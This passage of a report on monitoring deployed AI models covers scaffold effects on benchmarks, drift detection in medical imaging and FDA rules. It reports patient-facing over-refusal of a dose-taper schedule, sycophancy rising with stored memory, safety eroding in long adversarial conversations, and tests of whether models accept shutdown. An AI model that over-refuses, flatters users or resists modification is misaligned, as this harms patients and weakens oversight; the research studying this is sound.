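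Small differences in the results mean little. When the researchers changed only the number of helper agents that Codex CLI could run at once, GPT-5.4's score moved between 92.3% and 97.4%, a difference of two tasks, with no clear pattern. Reasoning effort also varied between some of the scaffolds, but neither that nor the two-task variation can explain a gap of 17 tasks.

The scaffold changed how GPT-5.4 worked. With CORE-Agent, it tried to read results from images of charts in 56% of runs, compared with 1% with Codex CLI. In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data were broken, and GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. With Codex CLI, it ran the code, diagnosed a crash, changed one setting and got the right answer. Opus 4.6, also using CORE-Agent, repaired the same broken links. So part of GPT-5.4's low score came from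 a faulty setup that a stronger or luckier agent could overcome.

Customer service tasks show a similar but less certain effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models with the four scaffolds supplied with tau-bench, a test with simulated customers. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's success rate by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one scaffold and came last with another. But each score comes from 15 tasks attempted once, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. If a model's true success rate were 50% with both scaffolds, two independent sets of 15 attempts would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences and treat the figures as estimates.

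They got a clearer result on their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. With this scaffold, seven models submitted identical data on one task and all scored a perfect 1.0 for accuracy. When the researchers made the models handle these steps themselves, four still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 scored zero. A company that moved one of the weaker models to a simpler scaffold could see it fail at a job it had seemed to do perfectly.

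### Rankings of models and of complete systems

Agent leaderboards rank results from many combinations of model and scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those rankings would hold if the tasks or scaffold changed. It draws on 22 benchmarks and reports detailed results for nine. Reliability runs from 0, when a ranking is all noise, to 1, when it would repeat perfectly. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a model with a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone.

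A leaderboard can thus be a good guide to which product to buy and a poor guide to which model is better. Adding tasks doesn't solve this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can rise only to

*σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MA</sub> / n)*

where *σ²<sub>M</sub>* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *σ²<sub>MA</sub>* is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.86 with six. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1 on every benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

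Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on an earlier version of CORE-Bench. Both estimates are imprecise, and the lower one could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.577. The high figure for CORE-Bench is compatible with the reversal between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 because the leaderboard covered 34 models of very different ability, and a change of scaffold is less likely to reverse a large gap than a small one.

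### Why an old capability assessment can be too low

A capability test measures what a model achieved with the tools testers gave it, so although a high score proves the model can do the tasks, a low score may mean only that the scaffold was poor. A regulator might consider a model safe to release because it completes only half of a set of dangerous tasks. If the test used a scaffold as unsuitable as CORE-Agent was for GPT-5.4, a user with a better scaffold might complete nearly all of them with the same weights.

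Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved every CORE-Bench task with at least one of three scaffolds. Choosing the best result for each task afterwards benefits from lucky runs, so the 100% success rate overstates what a user could expect. But someone trying to cause harm can also make several attempts and keep the one that works.

New tools can improve a model's performance by supplying facts it lacks, letting it run and correct its own code, or taking over steps where it tends to fail. Anyone with access to a model through a programming interface can write a scaffold for it without the developer's involvement. Gringras notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities. This makes their estimates more realistic, but only for the kinds of scaffold that exist at the time of the test.

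### The same medical case from a patient and a doctor

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 22 medical cases, each written both as a patient's question and as a doctor's request for advice. In one, a patient takes a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. The patient has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. In all five attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 warned the patient of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist described such a case, the model gave one all five times.

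Gringras, a physician, had listed the important steps for each case and marked those likely to conflict with a model's safety training. In the eight pairs of cases with detailed grading, five models covered 68.9% of these sensitive steps for patients and 82.0% for doctors. The gap was much smaller for the other steps, at 71.2% and 72.9%, so it was not just a result of doctors getting fuller answers overall.

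The size of the gap depends on the scorer. On a scale from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions, the average gap was 0.38 with Opus 4.6 as the scorer and 0.22 with Gemini 3 Flash. For Opus's own answers, the gap was 0.65 when Opus scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did. Under Gemini's scoring rules, a refusal counted as largely adequate if it pointed to some realistic source of help, and two doctors who used the same rules mostly agreed with Gemini's scores. Whether a patient should get a schedule at all is also debatable, since no guideline supports the ten-day schedule in Gringras's reference answer.

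Besides the user's profession, the paired questions differ in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and the doctor's version implies that a professional will oversee the treatment. Gringras could not determine which of these changed the models' responses. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, almost always after using up the permitted output length, though it returned text for all the patients' questions. The five-model averages exclude GPT-5.2.

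The averages for sensitive steps show how much a change in the mix of users could matter here. If doctors send a share *d* of the questions, the share of sensitive steps covered is

*68.9% × (1 − d) + 82.0% × d*

Suppose a hospital group launches a service whose questions come 90% from doctors, then opens it to the public, and the doctors' share falls to 10%. The average falls from 80.7% to 70.2%. The same calculation for each model gives these results:

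| Model | Patients | Doctors | 90% doctors | 10% doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.4% | 90.5% | 88.7% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| Mistral Large | 79.0% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.3% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.4% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 37.3% |

DeepSeek ranks first at launch but fourth after the service opens to the public, while Gemini rises from about third to first. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, because each figure is based on five attempts at each of eight cases. Gringras also chose cases in which caution and helpfulness conflict, so the change would be smaller for everyday medical questions.

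### Long conversations

Many tests consist of a single question, but users often explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either all at once or over several messages. Spreading them out lowered performance by an average of 39%. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. The models tended to guess at missing details early, propose a full solution too soon and then stick to it.

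Part of this drop may come from how the researchers simulated users. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, though a real person might. In its experiments, adding a program that rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clear restored much of the models' performance. A change to the scaffold could therefore reduce the problem without retraining, so the cause was not mainly a lack of ability.

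Safety can also decline over a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that nearly all answers were safe at the start of hostile conversations, but only about 45% were by the eleventh turn. Some conversations ran for about 100 turns, and the decline continued. The lowest rate of safe answers was 15%, for a version of Google's Gemma 4. The simulated users' messages became safer as the conversations went on while the models' answers became less safe, so the earlier turns evidently influenced the answers. These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary long conversations may be much safer.

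*SafeMT* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text gave more harmful answers in longer conversations. But the same harmful request could succeed after two turns, fail after four and six, and succeed again after eight, so testing at a single length could miss a harmful answer. Reminding the models of their safety rules during the conversation helped.

### Stored memory

Some chatbots keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so the model's input changes a little each time even if the operator edits nothing. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found that the models agreed with users' mistaken beliefs more often with these systems than when they were given the earlier chats themselves. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the chats. One plausible reason is that a short note keeps the user's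 opinion but drops the discussion around it.

A test with an empty memory therefore represents a user's first day, and its results may be too favourable for someone who has used the product for months. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked stored user profiles to more agreement with users in several models, but found no increase in GPT-5.1.

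## How soon a change can be detected and when to test again

Testers can't try every scaffold, kind of user and length of conversation before release, so operators also need to notice when a deployed system starts to behave differently. How soon they can notice depends mainly on what they measure. A breast screening service can see within a day that its model has suddenly started recalling more than twice as many women, but it may need well over a year to be sure that the model has started to miss a few more cancers.

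### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

An operator can monitor a model's inputs, its outputs, or the accuracy of its predictions. Guan and colleagues describe much the same procedure for all three. The operator chooses a reference, measures how far the current period differs from it, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a preset limit.

| What the operator watches | Examples | Usual delay | What it can't show |
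|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, image contrast, missing laboratory results, topics of users' questions | Minutes to days | Whether the change affects the model |
| Outputs | Average risk score, alerts per day, refusals | Minutes to days | Whether the outputs are right |
| Outcomes | Confirmed diagnoses, deaths, failed tasks | Days to years | What caused a decline |

Inputs can be checked first because they exist before the model runs. Michigan's alert counts and Grampian's recall rates were outputs, so they could have revealed a problem quickly. Outcomes are the only direct evidence of accuracy, but they can mislead when staff have acted on the predictions.

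### How a drift detector works

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested drift detectors on chest X-ray models with frozen weights. One of their detectors works like this:

1. Turn each image into a list of numbers. The X-ray model calculates 1,024 numbers from an image before its final step, and the researchers condensed these to 64.
2. Take 200 images from a reference period and 200 recent ones.
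3. Calculate the distance between the two groups.
4. Mix all 400 images, split them at random into two new groups of 200, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 999 times.
5. Raise an alarm if the real distance is larger than nearly all the random ones.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It depends on a similarity score, *k*, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical images and close to 0 for two very different ones. If *x* stands for reference images and *y* for recent ones, then

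*MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)*

If nothing has changed, recent images resemble reference images about as much as the images within each set resemble each other, so the terms roughly cancel. Comparing averages would miss some changes that MMD can detect. For example, two groups of patients can have the same average blood pressure even though one has many more very high and very low readings.

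The random splits show how large a distance chance alone can produce. If *b* of the 999 random distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + *b*) / 1,000. With 12 such distances, it is 0.013, below the usual alarm level of 0.05. When Badea and colleagues compared unaltered images with each other, their detectors raised one or two false alarms in every 30 tries, about as many as expected at that level.

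The calculation takes a few thousandths of a second once the model has processed the images, so the speed of detection depends on how long a hospital needs to collect enough cases.

### Chest X-rays as COVID-19 appeared

The pandemic let researchers test a detector on a change that any radiologist could see. From March 2020, many more chest X-rays showed hazy patches in both lungs, and fewer patients came to hospital with other illnesses. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 X-rays from 2016 to 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They adapted a model to the hospitals' 2016 X-rays, used it to identify 14 kinds of finding in later images, and compared samples of 500 images from separate 30-day periods. Their detector applied MMD to a combination of the images and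 the model's outputs.

The model's average AUROC stayed about the same through the first wave of COVID-19. The detector raised an alarm, but only after a delay. The pandemic reduced the number of patients, so the researchers had to widen the 30-day periods until each contained 500 images. A detector of this kind can therefore slow down while conditions are changing.

The steady AUROC doesn't prove that the model remained safe to use. The correct answers came from a program that extracted findings from radiologists' reports. Both the program and the model's 14 categories dated from before the pandemic, so the AUROC could not show whether the model handled COVID-19 well as a new disease. Averages can also hide changes in individual findings. When the researchers altered the mix of hospital sites, every averaged measure changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some findings changed more.

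The detector was better at catching changes when it had larger samples. In one experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the recent sample with images of men. With samples of 4,000, the detector raised an alarm once they had replaced 40% of the images. If half of the patients were men to begin with, that would bring the share to 70%, which is a large change. With samples of 500, it raised no alarm even when they replaced 50%. The hospitals produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so a detector that needs 4,000 recent images would take about a month to collect them there, and much longer at a small hospital.

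Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 set off an alarm, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference and warn that detectors may protect some groups less well than others.

Kore and colleagues recommend drift detection alongside performance checks, partly because it can show when a sample of checked cases no longer matches the current patients. Suppose a hospital reviews 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, in line with its mix of patients, and finds seven false alerts among the men and two among the women, a false alert rate of 9%. If the mix of patients reversed, the true rate would be about 19%, but a sample still split 90 to 10 would give 9%.

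The study covers one hospital system, one type of image and one pandemic, so it can't establish how long such a detector usually takes to raise an alarm, or whether acting on the alarm would have helped any patient.

### Alarms without harm

A detector can correctly detect a change in the data that does not affect the model's outputs. Badea and colleagues showed this by changing the 1,024 internal numbers in ways that the model's final step ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. The detector that monitored the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a detector that monitored the outputs never did.

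The researchers also changed the images themselves in 30 ways, such as by making them brighter or blurrier, and tested two models on each. The first detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. But changes in the outputs better predicted how much the error in the predicted probabilities would grow. The shift in the average probability predicted this growth with less than half the error of a simple guess based on the other kinds of alteration. For losses of AUROC, the same signal did worse than the guess. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of failure matters before choosing what to monitor.

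The percentages may not apply in a hospital, because both models ranked these images only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the alterations were artificial. The result about ignored changes follows from algebra, so it would also hold for a better model.

Badea and colleagues recommend a different response to each kind of alarm. If only the inputs have changed, staff should look into scanner settings, data processing and the mix of patients. They should recalibrate or withdraw the model only if outputs or outcomes also point to a problem, or if a rule agreed in advance requires it.

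### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, used a detector to decide when to update a model. They studied ten years of records from about 143,000 patients on general medical wards at seven hospitals. Their detector also uses MMD and does not require outcomes. It detected significant shifts between academic and community hospitals, among younger patients and among people admitted from nursing homes. It also detected shifts during the pandemic and after laboratories adopted a more sensitive troponin test.

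Some of these shifts made models perform worse. A model trained at academic hospitals did worse at community hospitals. When doctors ordered fewer of two common blood tests, predictions became less accurate for some patients, including those with respiratory disorders.

A model that researchers updated after alarms did better than one they left unchanged, especially during the pandemic. Updating every 120 days with the latest 60 days of data worked best. Updating too often risked fitting the model to temporary patterns or erasing older ones that still mattered.

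This is good evidence that alarms can help to time updates, at least in one city. It is weaker evidence that an alarm means a frozen model has become unsafe, because new data can improve a model even when the old version is no worse than before. The updates also required outcome data, which the alarms did not use. A detector without outcome data cannot find every concept shift. If a new treatment halved the death rate among patients whose records looked the same as before, the model's inputs and outputs would not change, but its predictions would be twice as high as they should be.

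### From one day to 17 months

The number of cases an operator needs depends on the size of the change. To detect a change from a known rate *p<sub>0</sub>* to a new rate *p<sub>1</sub>*, the usual approximation is

*n = (1.96 × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)))² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the change if it is real.

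In the earlier images that Kelly and colleagues studied, screening found cancer in 0.8% of women, and Google's model flagged 91% of those cancers. The table combines these figures with recall rates like Mia's in Grampian, where the service screened about 360 women a week. The lower sensitivities in the table are hypothetical.

| Change | Cases needed | Screens needed | Time in Grampian |
|---|---|---|---|
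| Recall rate rises from 13% to 30% | 38 screens | 38 | 1 day |
| Recall rate rises from 13% to 15% | 2,300 screens | 2,300 | 6 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls from 91% to 70% | 20 cancers | 2,500 | 7 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls from 91% to 85% | 206 cancers | 26,000 | 17 months |

A service could detect a jump like the one after Grampian's software upgrade almost at once, but it would not detect a loss of six cancers in every hundred until the middle of the following year. Detecting that loss within a group that makes up a tenth of the women would take 14 years.

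In practice, detection is likely to take even longer, because the formula assumes that the operator knows the old rate exactly. If the service had to estimate the old sensitivity from a sample of the same size, it would need about 460 cancers from each period. Kelly and colleagues also found that the women screened differed greatly from week to week, so 38 screens from one unusual clinic could give a misleading result.

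The table also leaves out cancers that screening missed. When Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted cancers found between screening rounds or at the next one, the same model's sensitivity was 54%, not 91%. A service tracking this figure has to wait more than three years for each result.

In the London deployment, screening found 73 cancers over the whole period. With so few cases, a sensitivity of 91% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the researchers could not have established a modest fall in sensitivity. But they were able to use the recall rate to reset the threshold after about two weeks.

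### Getting more from few outcomes

Operators can get more from a small number of confirmed outcomes by combining them with a second model's predictions, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the second model assesses many cases, clinicians check a random sample of them, and the operator corrects the model's average prediction by its average error in that sample. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes a version for clinical systems that have several such models of varying cost and accuracy.

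Suppose a frozen model is wrong in 10% of cases. If clinicians review 200 cases, their estimate of the error rate has a margin of error of plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. If a second model also judges 10,000 cases and disagrees with the clinicians about 4% of the time, the margin shrinks to 2.8 points, as if the clinicians had reviewed about 430 cases. The clinicians' sample has to be recent, because the second model may be drifting too.

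### Fifty-two false alarms a year

Watching more measures increases the chance of catching a problem but also the number of false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 measures every week at 5% significance runs 1,040 tests a year. Even if nothing changes, it should expect 52 false alarms. If the measures are independent, about 64% of weeks should have at least one. Staff who investigate an alarm most weeks and find nothing are likely to stop investigating, just as nurses may stop responding to sepsis alerts.

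The simplest remedy is a stricter alarm level. Dividing 5% by the 20 measures gives 0.25% per test, which reduces the expected number of false alarms to 2.6 a year. However, it also slows detection. In the screening example, detecting the jump in recall would take 68 screens instead of 38, and detecting the fall in sensitivity from 91% to 85% would take about 380 cancers, or two and a half years. A hospital may therefore use the strict level only for minor measures and watch a few important ones more closely.

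Requiring two alarms in a row also reduces false alarms to about 2.6 a year if the weeks are independent, but it delays every response by a week and makes a real change easier to miss. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, and to control charts, which hospitals can use to track small, persistent changes.

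One such chart, CUSUM, adds up deviations over time. Suppose the expected recall rate is 13% and the chart subtracts an allowance of one percentage point from each week's deviation. A week at 16% then adds 2 to the running total, and a week at 13% lowers it by 1, but never below zero. If the total starts at zero and the alarm level is 5, three weeks in a row at 16% set off the alarm, but a single week at 17% does not.

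Dolin and colleagues recommend separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen. For the second, they propose setting a tolerance, *τ*, and raising an alarm only when there is good evidence that

*performance before − performance now > τ*

Without a tolerance, an operator with a lot of data would get alarms about differences too small to matter. With 900,000 screens, even a rise in the recall rate from 13.0% to 13.1% would usually be statistically significant. Clinicians have to choose the tolerance, because it depends on how many missed cancers are acceptable, which can't be determined statistically.

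### Fixed test prompts for language models

A language model's operator can ask it the same questions at any time, without waiting for patients, and compare the answers with earlier ones. The cheapest tests use very short answers. Chauvin and colleagues checked online endpoints hourly and used random reshuffling, as in the X-ray detector, to judge whether two sets of next-token probabilities differed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists edited system prompts and quantization among the changes customers may want to detect. These tests can detect a change, but they can't show whether the model has become less safe.

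*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test of safety-related behaviour with a known level of noise. One set of 30 questions asks whether a model would turn down resources or powers that its task doesn't require. Another 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests, which the model should refuse. Another language model decides whether each answer is safe.

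Kaplan asked every question twice to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. On the questions about resources, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The differences were statistically significant for 2 of 40 model setups, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the scoring, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better judge. Adding new wordings of the same questions helps less, because a model tends to answer them alike.

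The smallest change the test can reliably detect is 2.8 times the standard error, where 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used above. On the questions about resources, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. On the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. Changes in rare failures take far more questions to detect. A tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

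Kaplan trained the models on bad medical advice, so most of the results don't concern frozen models. But the study also tested the original Qwen without retraining it, and it gave safe answers to 95.6% of the questions about resources with reasoning switched on and 82.8% with it off. Kaplan found that moving a model to a different server could shift its results by up to 3 points, so the 13-point gap is too large for a server change to explain. An operator who reduces reasoning to save time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default effort, should therefore repeat its safety tests at the new setting.

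Testing only one setting can also hide a fault in the weights. When three quarters of the added medical advice was harmful, Qwen with reasoning scored about the same as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower. An overall score can hide changes too. In a preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour barely changed, although safe answers about resources fell by 18 points.

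Operators of deployed models can deal with false alarms more easily than hospitals can. Running one measure every day at 5% significance produces about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating the test immediately after each alarm, and acting only if the second result is also significant, reduces this to about one.

### When the users change

A fixed set of prompts can't detect a change in what people ask. In the earlier example of a medical chatbot opened to the public, the average score fell only because a smaller share of users were doctors, so a fixed set would have shown no change.

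A test can also miss the effects of longer or stranger conversations. Kaplan placed 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice before each question to the original Qwen. The share of safe answers about resources changed by less than 1 percentage point, but the model failed to finish its answer to 55 of 790 questions, compared with none when the exchanges contained correct advice. An operator who looked only at finished answers would have missed the failures.

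Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, suggest running a prompt many times, recording how often each answer occurs, and then repeating this after rewording the prompt, adding details about the user or creating a stressful situation. One way to measure the difference between the two sets of answers is to add up the sizes of the changes in each answer's share and halve the total. For example, if a lending assistant moves from 70% approvals, 20% referrals and 10% refusals to 60%, 20% and 20%, the difference is 0.1. This measure doesn't show whether the new pattern is better or worse.

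Testers can't foresee every relevant prompt, and rare answers may never appear during testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts on average, testers who run that prompt 100 times will miss it about nine times out of ten.

To notice new users, an operator needs a second set of prompts, drawn regularly from recent conversations as far as privacy rules allow. If scores fall on the recent set but not on the fixed one, the questions have probably changed. If they fall on both, the system has probably changed. The operator can also keep scores for each type of user and recalculate the average as the mix of users shifts.

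### Scheduled and triggered tests

Operators can revalidate a service on a schedule or in response to an event. If they test once a year and problems start at random times, the average problem will have lasted six months before the next test. A triggered test can begin immediately, but only if someone knows about the change or a detector raises an alarm. No single event caused the gradual declines in Kopanitsa's four hospital models, so operators need both kinds of test.

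The testing schedule should depend on how quickly outcomes become known. Grampian's screening found about 12 cancers a month, which would give a monthly estimate of sensitivity a margin of error of 16 percentage points either way. It makes more sense to check the recall rate every week and sensitivity whenever enough cancers have accumulated.

The cases so far suggest these triggers:

| Trigger | Example | What to test first |
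|---|---|---|
| New equipment, image settings or data feed | The X-ray software upgrade in Grampian | The same cases processed both ways, and the share flagged |
| New serving software or lower precision | Kimi K2 on vLLM | Fixed prompts, tool calls and refusals |
| New instructions, tools or reasoning settings | Claude Code's length limit | The complete product, including long and resumed sessions |
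| New users or a new purpose | A medical chatbot opened to the public | Questions from the new users |
| New disease, treatment or diagnostic test | COVID-19 | Recent cases with confirmed outcomes |
| An unexplained change in outputs | The rise in sepsis alerts | A random sample of recent cases, with and without alerts |

If an alarm is based on inputs alone, staff should investigate the data first. If they can't find a harmless explanation, they should test the model's performance.

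Operators can't rely on being told about all of these changes. In breast screening, existing quality checks can help find unannounced ones. UK services regularly X-ray a standard test object, and *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used those images to look for differences in settings that may affect AI software. A service could make the same comparison after every routine check without exposing patients to radiation.

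### How much to repeat

A software change rarely requires a complete new study if the operator has kept old cases with known outcomes. Running the same cases through both versions removes the differences between patients from the comparison. Suppose an updated screening model misses 7% of all cancers that the old version caught, and catches 1% that the old version missed. A service could detect this net loss of 6 percentage points with about 170 stored cancers, before any patient is affected. Comparing different patients would take 460 cancers from before the update and 460 from after it.

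Stored cases can't represent a new disease, a new treatment or new users. To test how the system handles these changes, the operator needs recent cases and must wait for them to be labelled. The operator can save time by starting with the groups and sites that the change is most likely to affect.

A small test that finds no significant decline is weak evidence of safety. With 50 cancers, a service would miss a fall in sensitivity from 91% to 85% about two times in three. A better acceptance criterion requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above the lowest acceptable value. If that value is 85% and the true sensitivity is 91%, the service needs about 250 cancers for an 80% chance of passing. Under this criterion, the operator has to show that sensitivity is still acceptable, and so has a reason to collect enough data.

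### Choosing a response

If the operator knows which change caused the problem and can reverse it, reversing it is usually the best first step. Anthropic could remove a line from Claude Code's system prompt within days. A hospital can't reverse a pandemic, and often can't reverse an equipment upgrade, so it has to either adjust how it uses the model or replace the model.

A new threshold is suitable when the model still ranks cases well but flags too many or too few of them. Changing the threshold is quick and doesn't alter the weights, but the operator should check sensitivity as well as the number of alerts.

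Restricting a model's use makes sense when the problem affects an identifiable group, machine or task. In the Swiss study by Blum and colleagues, ProFound AI still missed many cancers on Philips machines even with a separate threshold for them. A service could stop using such a model on the affected machines and keep using it on others, if its software can reliably tell them apart. A chatbot's operator could similarly switch off one tool or refer one type of question to a person.

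**Suspension** is appropriate when errors could cause serious harm and the operator can't yet tell how common they are. The decision also depends on what replaces the model. Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts because nurses and doctors went on watching for sepsis themselves. A hospital that had reduced its staff after introducing a model would have less freedom to switch it off. If possible, the operator should keep the suspended model running without showing anyone its predictions, so that it can compare them with outcomes the model has not influenced.

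Retraining is the main option when the model no longer ranks cases well or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. It is also the slowest option, because it requires new outcomes and a full validation of the new model. The operator must also account for treatment that the old model's warnings prompted. The hospital must decide whether to restrict or suspend the old model until the new one passes validation.

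## What current rules require when a model has not been retrained

Nobody had altered the models in Michigan or Grampian when their alerts and recalls rose. Most rules in force in December 2026 may not require anyone to act in such a case, because they apply when a company changes its product or someone reports harm, and a change in patients, users or equipment often involves neither. The main exceptions are in Europe. Medical device manufacturers there must keep collecting data on how their products perform, and under an EU code for the most advanced AI models, new tools, more computing power and new uses can be reasons to reassess a model.

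### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Because AI products may need frequent updates, the agency can also approve a set of changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their impact, and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them.

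A US manufacturer with a product like Mia could use such a plan to get permission to reset the threshold after each upgrade of the X-ray machines. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer intends to make to its own product. When another company updates the machines, the AI product stays the same. Unless the plan includes monitoring for such updates, neither the plan nor the ordinary rule on changes requires anyone to retest the model.

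Adverse event reporting is triggered by actual or likely harm, so it applies whether or not the weights have changed. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They can choose whether to report malfunctions.

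Each of these reports describes a single event, but a gradual decline shows only in rates. Suppose a screening model's sensitivity falls from 91% to 85%, so that it misses 15 cancers in every hundred instead of nine. A doctor who looks at one of those 15 can't tell whether the model would have missed it before the decline, and may not think of it as a device failure at all. The patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) expanded its own reporting network in August to collect errors involving AI. This could bring in more reports, but each would still describe a single event.

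US manufacturers must also investigate complaints, and the FDA can order a follow-up study of a particular device. No general US rule requires a manufacturer or hospital to measure an AI device's accuracy at regular intervals, or to retest it when the patients or equipment change. Some software that advises doctors falls outside the legal definition of a device, so even the reporting duties don't apply to it.

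### Questions from the FDA, but no new duty

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) shows that the agency is aware of the problem. It says a device's performance may change with clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs, hospital infrastructure, user behaviour, workflow and clinical guidelines. These cover nearly every cause in the hospital cases. It notes that tests on old data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing environment. The FDA asked what triggers closer assessment of a device and how people define and respond to a decline in performance. It stressed that it was not proposing any policy, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

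In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The paper contains 26 questions, some about monitoring. It is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA proposes stricter expectations for devices that act more independently or whose use has more serious clinical consequences. According to the law firm Katten (2026), manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own.

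That could be difficult for a manufacturer whose device depends on a language model hosted by another company. Under the FDA's proposal, the model's developer could give the agency a confidential file about the model. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise any medical use, and that the manufacturer would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. The manufacturer could therefore be responsible for a model whose host can change the serving software without telling the manufacturer.

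The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). In October, US and UK officials were still discussing how to develop suitable frameworks (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*). The FDA has made AI one of its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

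The most practical step came on December 3, when ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to Yesil, a group of US hospitals will contribute data covering 12 months after deployment, and ECRI will publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If data collection starts only then, a full year's results can't appear before 2028. The project could show how often performance changes, which adverse event reports can't. But it creates no new enforcement powers, and it won't show every hospital whether its own devices still work.

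### Medical devices in the EU and Great Britain

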